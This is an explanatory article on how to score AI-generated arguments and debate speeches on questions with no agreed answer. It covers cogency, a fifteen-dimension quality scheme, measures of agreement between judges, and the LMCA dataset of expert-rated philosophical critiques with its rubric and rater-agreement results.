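# Evaluating AI-generated arguments and debates when there is no agreed right answer

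## What can be scored when nobody agrees on the right answer?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an essay, a rebuttal or both sides of a formal debate on almost any question. If the question has a known answer, grading is fairly easy because the grader can compare the model's answer with the correct one. But many questions people argue about have no agreed answer, such as whether utilitarianism is the right theory of ethics or whether the law should permit surrogacy. For these questions, graders have to score something other than the conclusion. They could score several different qualities, and a text that does well on one can do badly on another.

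For *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write 600-word opening speeches on debate motions, which are statements that one side defends and the other opposes. One example is its speech for the motion "We should increase fuel tax", which runs roughly as follows. Burning fuel warms the climate, and people burn less of it when it costs more. Drivers also damage other people's health, and the tax makes them pay for that. The revenue can repair roads and fund public transport. Poorer households would feel the tax most, but rebates from the revenue can make up for it. Higher fuel prices also give companies a reason to develop electric vehicles. The speech lists Sweden, Norway and Germany as countries where such taxes have worked.

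### Why the answer key is missing

The motion lacks an agreed answer for three different reasons, and each makes a different kind of trouble for a grader.

Part of the dispute is about questions that have a right answer nobody can currently establish. There is an answer to how much a given tax would cut a country's emissions over twenty years, but learning it for certain would require two copies of the country, one with the tax and one without. Mathematics has purer cases, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It is either true or false, and mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it, but nobody has found one.

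On other points, the experts disagree even about how to find the answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if it has no realistically accessible answer and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Free will and consciousness are standard examples. Social questions can be like this too. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, discusses interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people what causes school failure, reoffending and unemployment. Kuhn picked those topics because they have neither a known answer nor a single way to reach one. In the fuel-tax debate, what price to put on a premature death, or on warming a century from now, looks like a question of this sort.

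Two people could accept every forecast and method and still vote differently because their values differ. One might care more about cheap travel for people on low incomes, and the other about future generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, moral claims play an important part in everyday arguments, although it is unclear whether they can be true or false. A critic can instead ask whether such a claim is reasonable.

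If the missing answer is a fact, later evidence may show that a grader got it wrong. If the experts dispute the method, a grader from one school is liable to mark down work from another. If the question depends on values, who sits on the panel will partly determine the average score, and adding more judges with the same outlook won't help. The fuel-tax motion has all three problems, which is probably normal for a political motion. Cooper and colleagues think experts can get around these problems by using a written rubric to grade the argument and leaving the conclusion open, because on philosophical issues people find it easier to evaluate arguments than conclusions.

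### Four things a score can measure

*Soundness of reasoning* is how well the stated reasons support the conclusion. In GPT-4.1's fuel-tax speech, the tax is supposed to make people burn less fuel and also provide a "sustainable revenue stream" for infrastructure, but it would raise less money as fuel use fell. The speech also commits the revenue to roads, public transport and rebates without giving a figure for any of them. These flaws don't refute the motion, and a defender could reply that fuel use falls slowly enough for the money to last for decades. But that reply isn't in the speech, and a grader of its reasoning should take off marks.

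*Persuasive effect* is the average change in people's stated agreement after they read an argument, compared with a control group that did not read it. The speech might do fairly well on this measure because it is fluent, names respectable countries, and answers the objection that many listeners would think of first. Its revenue problem would not make it less persuasive to readers who missed the problem. The same speech would have almost no effect on people who already wanted a higher tax, because their agreement would already be high, but its reasoning would be no worse. The only way to measure the effect is to ask people for their views before and after reading, or to compare groups.

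*Performance under debate rules* is how well a speaker does what the format rewards. Sternlicht and colleagues told their judges to imagine being in the audience of a competitive debate and to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the text was a good opening speech for supporting the topic. An opening speaker has no opponent to answer yet, so the role may require only a clear order and a reply to one likely objection. In a full debate, much would depend on the other side. If the judge may weigh only the points that the debaters raise, and the opponent overlooks the revenue problem, GPT-4.1's side can win despite the flaw.

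*Help to a judge seeking the truth* is how much closer a judge gets to the right answer by reading the argument or debate. A persuasive one-sided speech can do harm by this measure, since a judge who knew nothing about fuel taxes would come away more confident without having learned what the rebates would cost. An able opponent could make the same speech useful by drawing out what it omits, so the measure suits a whole debate better than a single text. Somebody has to know the right answer to tell whether the judge moved towards it, which researchers can arrange with test questions but not with the fuel tax.

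The purposes behind these measures are old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scheme by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe in which different kinds of dialogue have different norms. In an inquiry, people try to establish what is true and hold one another to strict standards of evidence. In a quarrel, which Walton and Krabbe call eristic dialogue, people try to beat their opponent and may use exaggeration and insults if these help them win. An exaggerated figure in the fuel-tax speech would be a fault in an inquiry but might help in a quarrel.

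### Cogent arguments

In traditional logic, an argument is sound if its premises (the reasons it gives) are true and its conclusion must be true whenever they are. That standard is of limited use on a contested motion, because people disagree about whether some of the premises are true. It also gives odd results even when nobody disputes the premises. In *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) give the example "All cats are mammals, therefore, all cats are mammals", which is sound but could never convince anyone of anything. They compare it with the argument that an orange was organically grown because it has an "Organic" sticker. Someone may have put the sticker on the wrong orange, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, but in an ordinary shop it is a good argument.

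Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed a different test in their 1977 textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*, and Govier adopted it with small changes. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. A premise is acceptable if the intended audience could rationally believe it, whether or not anyone can prove it.

GPT-4.1's premise that transport produces nearly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide emissions is probably acceptable to most audiences, since it is attributed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The health costs of burning fuel are relevant, but the closing promise that countries which act now will lead the economy of this century is much less relevant, because it would support almost any climate policy equally well. The speech is weakest on sufficiency. It gives reasons for taxing fuel, but the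 present rate might already cover the harm, so these are not yet reasons for taxing it *more*. GPT-4.1 addresses this only by calling fuel "artificially cheap". Sternlicht and colleagues also print a human debater's speech on the same motion, with its stumbles left in. That debater did somewhat better, saying that fuel prices and fuel taxes are both low in the United States by the standards of other developed countries, and explaining why polluters should pay in proportion to the damage.

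Govier states explicitly that a cogent argument can have a false conclusion. Its premises may be reasonable to believe but false, or they may support the conclusion well without guaranteeing it. So one person can have a cogent argument for a claim while another has a cogent argument against it. This is the standard's main attraction for grading contested motions, because a grader can give high marks to the best speech on each side.

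*Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (2013) contains a compromise between requiring true premises and requiring acceptable ones. A good argument must have true premises, and an argument is good *relative to its audience* if the audience is justified in accepting them as true. A grader can use both standards. Anyone can look up the emissions figure, so if GPT-4.1 had got it wrong, the speech should lose marks no matter how many listeners would have believed it. For a premise about fairness, a grader may only be able to ask that it be acceptable to reasonable people.

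Judges are also likely to agree more easily about the worst arguments. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that people can identify features of objectively bad arguments even if nobody can settle the criteria for good ones. For example, on the fuel-tax motion, an older model, GPT-2, wrote a speech recommending that the state tax fuels "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". That condition can never be met, so judges can mark the speech down whatever their views on transport policy.

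### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Cogency covers the logical side of an argument. Theorists since the ancient Greeks have recognised two other aspects: rhetoric, which concerns the effect on an audience, and dialectic, which concerns the exchange between people who disagree. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, turned this division into a scheme of 15 dimensions that judges can score: one for each of the three aspects, eleven narrower dimensions under them, and overall quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes the scheme as the most commonly adopted one in the field. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same three aspects for comparisons by AI judges, which are language models that score arguments in place of people.

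| Aspect and heading | Dimension | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: cogency | Local acceptability | Is the premise rationally worthy of belief? |
| | Local relevance | Does the premise count for or against the conclusion? |
| | Local sufficiency | Do the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion? |
| Rhetoric: effectiveness | Credibility | Does the author come across as worthy of belief? |
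| | Emotional appeal | Do the emotions it creates make the audience more open to the arguments? |
| | Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous and free of needless complexity? |
| | Appropriateness | Does the language suit the issue and support credibility and emotion? |
| | Arrangement | Do the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order? |
| Dialectic: reasonableness | Global acceptability | Would the audience accept these arguments, and the way the author puts them, as worth considering? |
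| | Global relevance | Does the text help people reach a conclusion on the issue? |
| | Global sufficiency | Does the text rebut the objections that one could anticipate? |

Under this scheme, the fuel-tax speech would score highest on rhetoric, especially for clarity and arrangement. On dialectic, it would get some credit for the rebates but lose some for never considering that the present tax might be high enough. Govier would not require arguers to answer every objection, since objections are endless. She asks them to pick out the ones that need and merit a reply.

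The three aspects only partly match the four things a score can measure. Logic is close to soundness of reasoning. Effectiveness differs from persuasive effect because it is a judge's opinion about whether a text would persuade, not a measure of what happens to the audience. Reasonableness is even less like winning a debate, because a debater can win without bringing anyone nearer to agreement.

### Reliability and validity

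Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same argument give the same score, and validity is how far that score measures what its users take it to measure. A word count of the speech is perfectly reliable, because everyone who counts the words will get the same number, but it is not a valid measure of reasoning. Length can affect validity in real studies too. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained programs to predict expert scores on the 15 dimensions from the text alone, and warned that a length bias in the collection of arguments "impedes full validity".

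Poor reliability also limits what a comparison with human scores can show. If those scores are noisy, even a perfect judge cannot match them completely, and the best score it could get is called the ceiling. Averaging many people's ratings reduces the noise, and the older speeches that Sternlicht and colleagues used were each rated by 15 people. But an average can hide a real split. A mean of 3 for the fuel-tax speech could come from listeners who mostly gave it a 3, or from half giving it a 1 and half a 5. On a question about values, that split may be the most important thing to know.

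Researchers measure agreement between judges in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Suppose judge A scores four speeches 5, 4, 3 and 2, and judge B scores the same speeches 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judges never give a speech the same score, but they rank all four in the same order.

Cohen's kappa starts from exact matches and corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

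A and B never give a speech the same score, so their observed agreement is 0. Each judge gives a 2 to a quarter of the speeches, a 3 to another quarter and a 4 to another, so they would match by chance 3 × 1/16 of the time, or about 0.19. Kappa is therefore (0 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19), or about −0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so by this measure A and B agree less than two people who scored at random but used each score as often as they do.

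That seems harsh, since B is only ever one point away. Weighted kappa gives partial credit by making the penalty grow with the gap between the scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap. Every observed gap is 1, so the average penalty is 1. The average penalty expected by chance, calculated by pairing each of A's scores with each of B's, is 3.5. The result is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. With linear weights, where the penalty is the gap itself, the result is 0.33.

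Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of speeches that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. (Variants exist for ties.) Four speeches make six pairs, and A and B agree on all six, so tau is 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is also 1, because B's score is always A's minus one. Unlike tau, it is sensitive to spacing. If B had given 5, 3, 2 and 1, tau would still be 1, but Pearson would fall to 0.98.

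Now add a judge C, who gives 5, 4, 2 and 3, matching A on the two best speeches and swapping the other two.

| Measure of agreement | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |

C is the better substitute for A by every version of kappa, but B is better by tau and Pearson. B's severity doesn't matter for choosing the best speeches, but it does for deciding which speeches deserve at least a 4, because A would pass two and B only one. Sternlicht and colleagues found the same reversal with real judges. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a higher kappa with human raters than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but a lower tau. They attribute this to the spread of scores, since models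 that give high and low scores about as often as people do tend to have higher kappas, even if they order the speeches less well.

Reports of kappa should also state the weighting. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two people rated the quality of reasoning tasks, and the same ratings gave a kappa of 0.836 unweighted and 0.903 with quadratic weights. Both figures are high, but the tasks had a tight rubric, and arguments are harder to rate.

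Wachsmuth and colleagues first had seven of their own group score 20 comments. Agreement was at most 0.22 on any dimension by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two judges. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines, and had three experts score 320 arguments from 1 to 3. On the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, the best-agreeing pair reached 0.51 for overall quality, 0.44 for cogency and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Agreement improved but was still moderate, and using the best pair makes the improvement look larger. They also report that at least two of the three experts agreed between 87.5% and 98% of the time. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because three people choosing at random among three scores would produce a majority 78% of the time.

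Validity is also a problem, because the experts' separate scores may not measure separate qualities. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a Pearson correlation of 0.81, and both correlated closely with overall quality. Good reasoning may make a text more persuasive, as theory suggests, or the experts may have formed one general impression and recorded it several times. Ivanova and Gubelmann checked the individual scores and found that one expert had given the local and global versions of each of three criteria (acceptability, relevance and sufficiency) the same score more than 80% of the time. In a separate collection of arguments by other researchers, one of the two raters gave logic and dialectic the same score in 84% of cases.

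Their explanation is that the judges saw isolated arguments, with no opponent or stated audience, and so had to imagine both. They recommend scoring an isolated argument only for relevance and sufficiency, and leaving acceptability and the rest of dialectic until the judge knows the audience and what the other side has said. That seems right for the fuel-tax speech. Commuters with a good railway and farmers without a bus will have different views on whether it has answered the objections that matter, and a judge who doesn't know which group GPT-4.1 was addressing has to guess.

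## Can experts grade an argument without agreeing on its conclusion?

Cooper and colleagues give raters a position and a critique of it, then ask how much the critique weakens the position. This provides some of the context that an isolated argument lacks. They think arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and easier still when raters can see the claims an argument responds to. They add that rating one aspect at a time sometimes helps too.

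People who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, can still agree on a good deal about the objections to it. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that consequences aren't all that matters, and cite the trolley problem, a family of cases in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on how a death comes about as well as on how many people die. Or he could object that utilitarianism breaks down if the amount of good in the world is infinite. The trolley objection is more central, but it will always rely on intuitions, while Bob can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute. If Alice had said she was only considering finite worlds, the infinity objection would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already discussed the theory's counterintuitive results, merely citing the trolley problem would be a weak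 objection.

Cooper and colleagues concede that they can't offer much theoretical justification for this thesis. They point instead to philosophical practice, where few big debates have ended but both sides often accept that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, but people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on how good it is. Ethics students learn about trolley problems, for example, but philosophers still disagree about how badly these damage utilitarianism. To test the thesis, somebody has to collect ratings and see how much they differ.

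### Positions, critiques and ratings

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). The first version comes from their September 2025 paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues released a larger version in August 2026, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
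| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper did not rate | 5 | 16 |

Most of the details below about the raters come from the 2025 version. Its positions cover decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The largest groups of positions come from books (168) and from magazines, blogs and forums (108), and others come from philosophy coursework or language models. Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, and some ratings take more than half an hour, according to the 2025 announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*.

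Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, Cooper and colleagues generated many, had their best AI judges rate them, and added those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. So the dataset isn't a fair sample of what models write.

The raters normally couldn't see who or what had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a language model. Model-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a rater who recognised the style could guess the quality before weighing the argument. People wrote some of the weak critiques too, which makes style a slightly less reliable guide. In one test portion used for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 follow-up, people wrote 42 of the 100 critiques that the expert scored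 at 0.1 or below.

### What the raters score

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | Question for the rater | Meaning of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? | The position would collapse |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? | It contains no false claims |
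| Clarity | After some effort, can the rater pin down what the critique is arguing? | The meaning is reasonably precise |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument? | All of it |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? | It raises only one |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | It refutes the position and is otherwise high in quality |

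A high score for "dead weight" is bad, and a high score for "single issue" is neither good nor bad. "Clarity" has little to do with how easy an argument is to read, since a dense but rigorous proof would generally get a 1.

A critique's centrality is roughly the largest fraction by which it could reduce the probability of a position's conclusion. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, that they are independent, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X could at most lower Z's chance from 75% to 50%. This is a drop of one third, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3.

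Strength is the proportion by which the critique should reduce belief in the claims it attacks, for someone who had found them compelling. Raters have to imagine such a person even if they already reject the position themselves, and they shouldn't mark a critique down because it is familiar to them. Only reasons about the matter itself count. The remark that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, has a strength of 0 as a critique of a defence of dualism. A complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" also has a strength of 0, unless the critic says which claims and what is wrong with them. Both remarks might sway an audience, so these rules separate strength from persuasive effect.

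Raters also give little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning one that anyone who would write the position must already know. For example, if someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, replying that the policy could have unspecified downsides earns no credit. If a position has two plausible readings, raters base most of the critique's score on the reading under which it does worse.

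Centrality and strength are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important test. The critic is right that it fails, but the test hardly matters. One rater may think the critique targets the whole case for approval voting but weakens it only slightly, and give it centrality 1 and strength 0.2. Another may think it targets only the claim that approval voting passes the test, which it refutes, and give it centrality 0.2 and strength 1. Both raters think the critique weakens the case for approval voting by about a fifth. Centrality times strength is 0.2 for both, so Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they compare raters or score models.

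Using the product also prevents a critic from losing marks for attempting more. Suppose X and Y together make up a position, and refuting X would remove 40% of the position's support. A critique that refutes X and stops there gets 0.4 × 1. One that also attacks Y, but unsuccessfully, gets 1 × 0.4, which is the same. Raters instead penalize the failed attack on Y under correctness. For the overall score, raters start from the product and adjust it. Insight and good writing might raise a 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by padding and errors might get only 0.5.

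### Two critiques of one argument

One position in the dataset is an attempt to cross the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that statements about how things are can never, by themselves, establish how anyone ought to act. The position offers this argument as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
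3. So Bertie does have a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The conclusion does follow, and both premises look like descriptions, one of what a person believes and the other of how reliable her beliefs are.

One critique in the dataset accepts that the argument is valid but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The objection fails because the word "ought" appears in premise 1 only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believed that nobody has moral duties could accept the premise without contradiction. The mistake is easy to miss, and Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the critique 0.9.

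According to a different critique, the hidden "ought" is in premise 2. The argument works only if the claim that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. That is a sweeping moral claim. The same three raters gave this critique 1, 0.95 and 1.

Both critiques conclude that the argument does not bridge the gap, and all three raters gave both full marks for centrality. So the raters can't have been grading the conclusion. The critiques differ in their reasons, which the raters could check by asking what someone who accepts each premise is committed to.

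Even here, the detailed scores aren't identical. Oesterheld gave the premise 1 critique 0.2 for correctness, and the others gave it 0. Oesterheld seems to have followed the rubric more closely, because the critique contains one true claim, that the argument is valid. This difference doesn't affect the overall score.

### From ratings to a measure of error

To compare a judge with an expert, Cooper and colleagues need a single number for how far apart their ratings are. One obvious choice is the average squared error: take the difference between the two scores for each critique, square it, and average. This has an awkward side effect. Imagine that the expert gives only 0s and 1s, and that a model can tell which is which 80% of the time. If the model also answers 0 or 1, it is off by 1 in a fifth of cases, for an average squared error of 0.2. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the average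 is

0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² ≈ 0.16

The model is no better at judging arguments than before, but its error has dropped by a fifth because squaring gives large misses so much weight. A judge that can't tell good arguments from bad ones gets the lowest squared error by giving them all the same middling score. This problem affected the 2025 tests, where only a few of the leading models had a lower squared error on overall scores than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3.

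Their main alternative measures whether the model ranks critiques in the same order as the expert. They take every pair of critiques of the same position to which the expert gave different scores, and count how often the model ranks the two in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half an error. This is Kendall's tau in another form. But it gives swapping critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 the same weight as swapping critiques scored 1 and 0, although a gap of 0.02 is probably noise. So they multiply each error by the gap between the expert's two scores and divide the total by the number of pairs to get what they call the weighted pairwise ranking error.

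Suppose an expert scores critiques A, B and C of one position at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model scores them at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's gap | Does the model agree on the order? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Yes | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | Yes | 0 |

The error is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. If the model had swapped B and C instead, the error would have been only 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.1. Rating every critique the same doesn't help, because each tie adds half of that pair's gap. Giving all three critiques 0.5 would produce an error of 0.27. A completely reversed order would score only 0.53 in this example, and random ratings scored 0.173 on the real dataset, so an error of 0.1 is much less impressive than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

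Ranking has its own drawback, which is that it can't use a position with a single critique, and 163 of the 442 positions in the 2025 version had only one. It also can't tell whether a 0.9 from a model means what a 0.9 from an expert means. For these purposes Cooper and colleagues use a second measure, built from the absolute differences between two sets of scores:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

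Each term here is the difference between the two raters' scores on that item. If the expert scores the critique below 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall score count, each weighted by half, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't say much about its strength. Nguyen and Cooper differ by 0.045 on the critique of Aunt Dahlia's premise 1.

The 2026 release has a simpler headline score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better on this measure but worse on the other two, so readers need to check which one an LMCA result uses.

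### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues ran a separate test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated every critique, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23, so each critique had four to six raters. Each person first rated alone. The raters then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours. Under the instructions, they could change a score only because of a point about the position or critique, not merely because others disagreed.

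The table shows how far each person's scores were from the average of everyone's final scores. The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| The critiques that all six people rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 |

These figures slightly overstate the raters' accuracy, because the average includes each rater's own final scores. Still, even their first ratings were closer to the average than those of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, which was 0.169 away on the full set. The raters also agreed much more on order than on exact scores. Their first ratings had errors of only 0.007 to 0.024 on the ranking measure, though these numbers are very uncertain because the set is so small.

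Most of the large initial disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critic must supply to refute a position. Large gaps on correctness often came from bad estimates of what fraction of the claims were true, and the raters settled these easily. In the end, all but three of the large disagreements shrank to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two people.

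In one of the three, the raters disagreed over interpretation and still found each other's readings implausible. Another concerned a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, moving households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live, and that planners shouldn't override it for the sake of equality. It is unclear how much this reply is worth, since anyone who proposes forced relocation has presumably heard of this right. The raters' overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

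The last example was a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic imagines two people without legs, one born that way and one whose government removed them just after birth, and finds it odd that one should be free to walk and the other not. Cooper gave the critique 0.35, and the other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. By the distance formula, Cooper and Oesterheld are about 0.40 apart, nearly nine times as far as Cooper and Nguyen on Aunt Dahlia.

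The test also gives an estimate of how well a judge could possibly score. If the final averages are treated as the truth, a perfect judge would differ from Cooper's first ratings by 0.126 and from her double-checked ratings by 0.079. For the 2026 release, Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of roughly 85 out of 100, or a correlation of about 0.85. The best models still score well below that.

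In measurement theory, if a rating is the true quality plus random error, the highest possible correlation with it is the square root of its reliability. By that rule, 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72, which is how well two equally noisy sets of ratings should correlate. That would be high for expert judgement of complicated texts. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives figures for single reviewers of research proposals of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.23 from some studies, but 0.80 from another that modelled more of the review process. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for agreement among seven joke writers on how funny a text is, above the 0.22 that Wachsmuth and colleagues reached in their first attempt at rating arguments.

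These comparisons need care because a correlation rises when the items differ widely in quality. LMCA mixes very bad critiques with excellent ones, whereas most proposals for a competitive grant are decent. The raters in the LMCA test also had a long rubric and plenty of time. The square-root formula counts any bias the raters share as part of the true quality, so it can't show whether their common standard is good.

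### Whose standard is it?

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and for most of them hers is the only rating. A high score on LMCA therefore mainly shows that a model's ratings agree with hers. Relying on one rater has an advantage, because one person is more likely than a changing panel to apply the same standard to every critique of a position. But if she has a blind spot, it affects ratings throughout the dataset.

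Cooper and colleagues try to meet this objection with second ratings. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average. Kastner's differed by 0.159 on 127 critiques, and Nguyen's by 0.151 on 103. GPT-5's differed by between 0.20 and 0.21 on each of these sets. So Cooper's ratings aren't unusual among her colleagues, but the group as a whole may be unusual. The four main raters wrote the paper together, and the 2026 release lists all four as researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

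The Aunt Dahlia example shows how that could happen. A defender of the argument might say that premise 2 doesn't mention a duty or imply one by itself. It implies a duty only when combined with a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and an ordinary description of a reliable person can do the same. That reply may not succeed, but a panel that took it seriously might give the critique of premise 2 a 0.7 instead of a 1, and would probably still score it far above the critique of premise 1. Outsiders seem more likely to change the exact scores than the order of such a pair.

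A different way to limit one person's influence is to have a second expert check the grading criteria. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, experts wrote a separate list of weighted criteria for each of 1,000 moral cases, and another experienced expert reviewed each list. An AI judge then checks which of the criteria, 23,018 in total, a model's answers meet. This method requires experts to decide what good reasoning about a case would include, but not which action is right.

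Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found faults in these lists despite the second expert. By their count, 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own generality requirement, and rewriting them to comply raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Models asked to write lists for the same cases included many relevant considerations that the experts had left out. In a comparison of 100 cases, points found only in a model's list outnumbered points found only in the expert's by more than two to one.

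Their method probably overstates how well the models do to some extent. They used language models to match the lists, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of what the experts had written, compared with 89% for the best model. A test on which weak and strong models do almost equally well doesn't measure much skill. But the basic complaint is still valid, because a checklist written in advance gives no credit for a good reason that its writer didn't think of. The LMCA rubric avoids this by setting out how to judge a reason without listing the possible reasons. Its weakness is that the rater has to understand every critique afresh and may misread one.

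### Did discussion make the ratings better?

People who spend eight hours talking to colleagues may end up agreeing for social reasons, and research on grant panels gives some grounds for this worry. Reviewers' scores generally move closer together after discussion, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, although some studies estimate that discussion moves a proposal across the funding line in only 10% to 13% of cases. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which examines a European Union grant scheme, cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. This can happen when two panels each agree internally but give the same proposal different scores. In the European scheme, reviewers agreed closely even before they met.

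Some details of the LMCA test are evidence against simple conformity. Three large disagreements remained after all those hours, including one in which Cooper, who had rated more critiques than anybody else, was far below the other three. Cooper had also double-checked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, though she could see the ratings of AI judges. Checking alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to where the group ended up. She thought the AI ratings had helped little compared with looking again. Part of the improvement is automatic, because her final scores contribute to the average and presumably resemble her checked ones. Still, much of the noise in her first ratings seems to have come from ordinary oversights, which a second look can correct without social pressure.

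The final averages all come from one group. Having a second group rate the same 52 critiques separately would show how much of the agreement is due to the arguments and how much to the meetings. Cooper and colleagues keep each original rating alongside its revisions, so users of the data can choose the scores from before any discussion.

### Arguments that rest on intuitions

The hardest objection to the thesis is that some arguments can't be graded without taking a side on the conclusion. If a position openly depends on the existence of God, and a critique simply denies that God exists, the rater's own view of God affects the scores for strength and correctness. The example of the two people without legs is subtler. A reader who thinks of freedom as the absence of interference won't find it odd that only one of them is unfree, and a reader who finds it very odd is already closer to the critic's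 conclusion. Cooper and colleagues told raters to consider what other people would find intuitive as well as their own reactions, but they admit that their own intuitions still influenced the ratings.

They reply that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. They also mention a critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. The thesis predicts this result, but it is only one critique, and the agreement they describe came after discussion. A stronger test would be to ask every rater for an opinion on each conclusion beforehand, then check whether raters give higher scores to critiques they already agree with.

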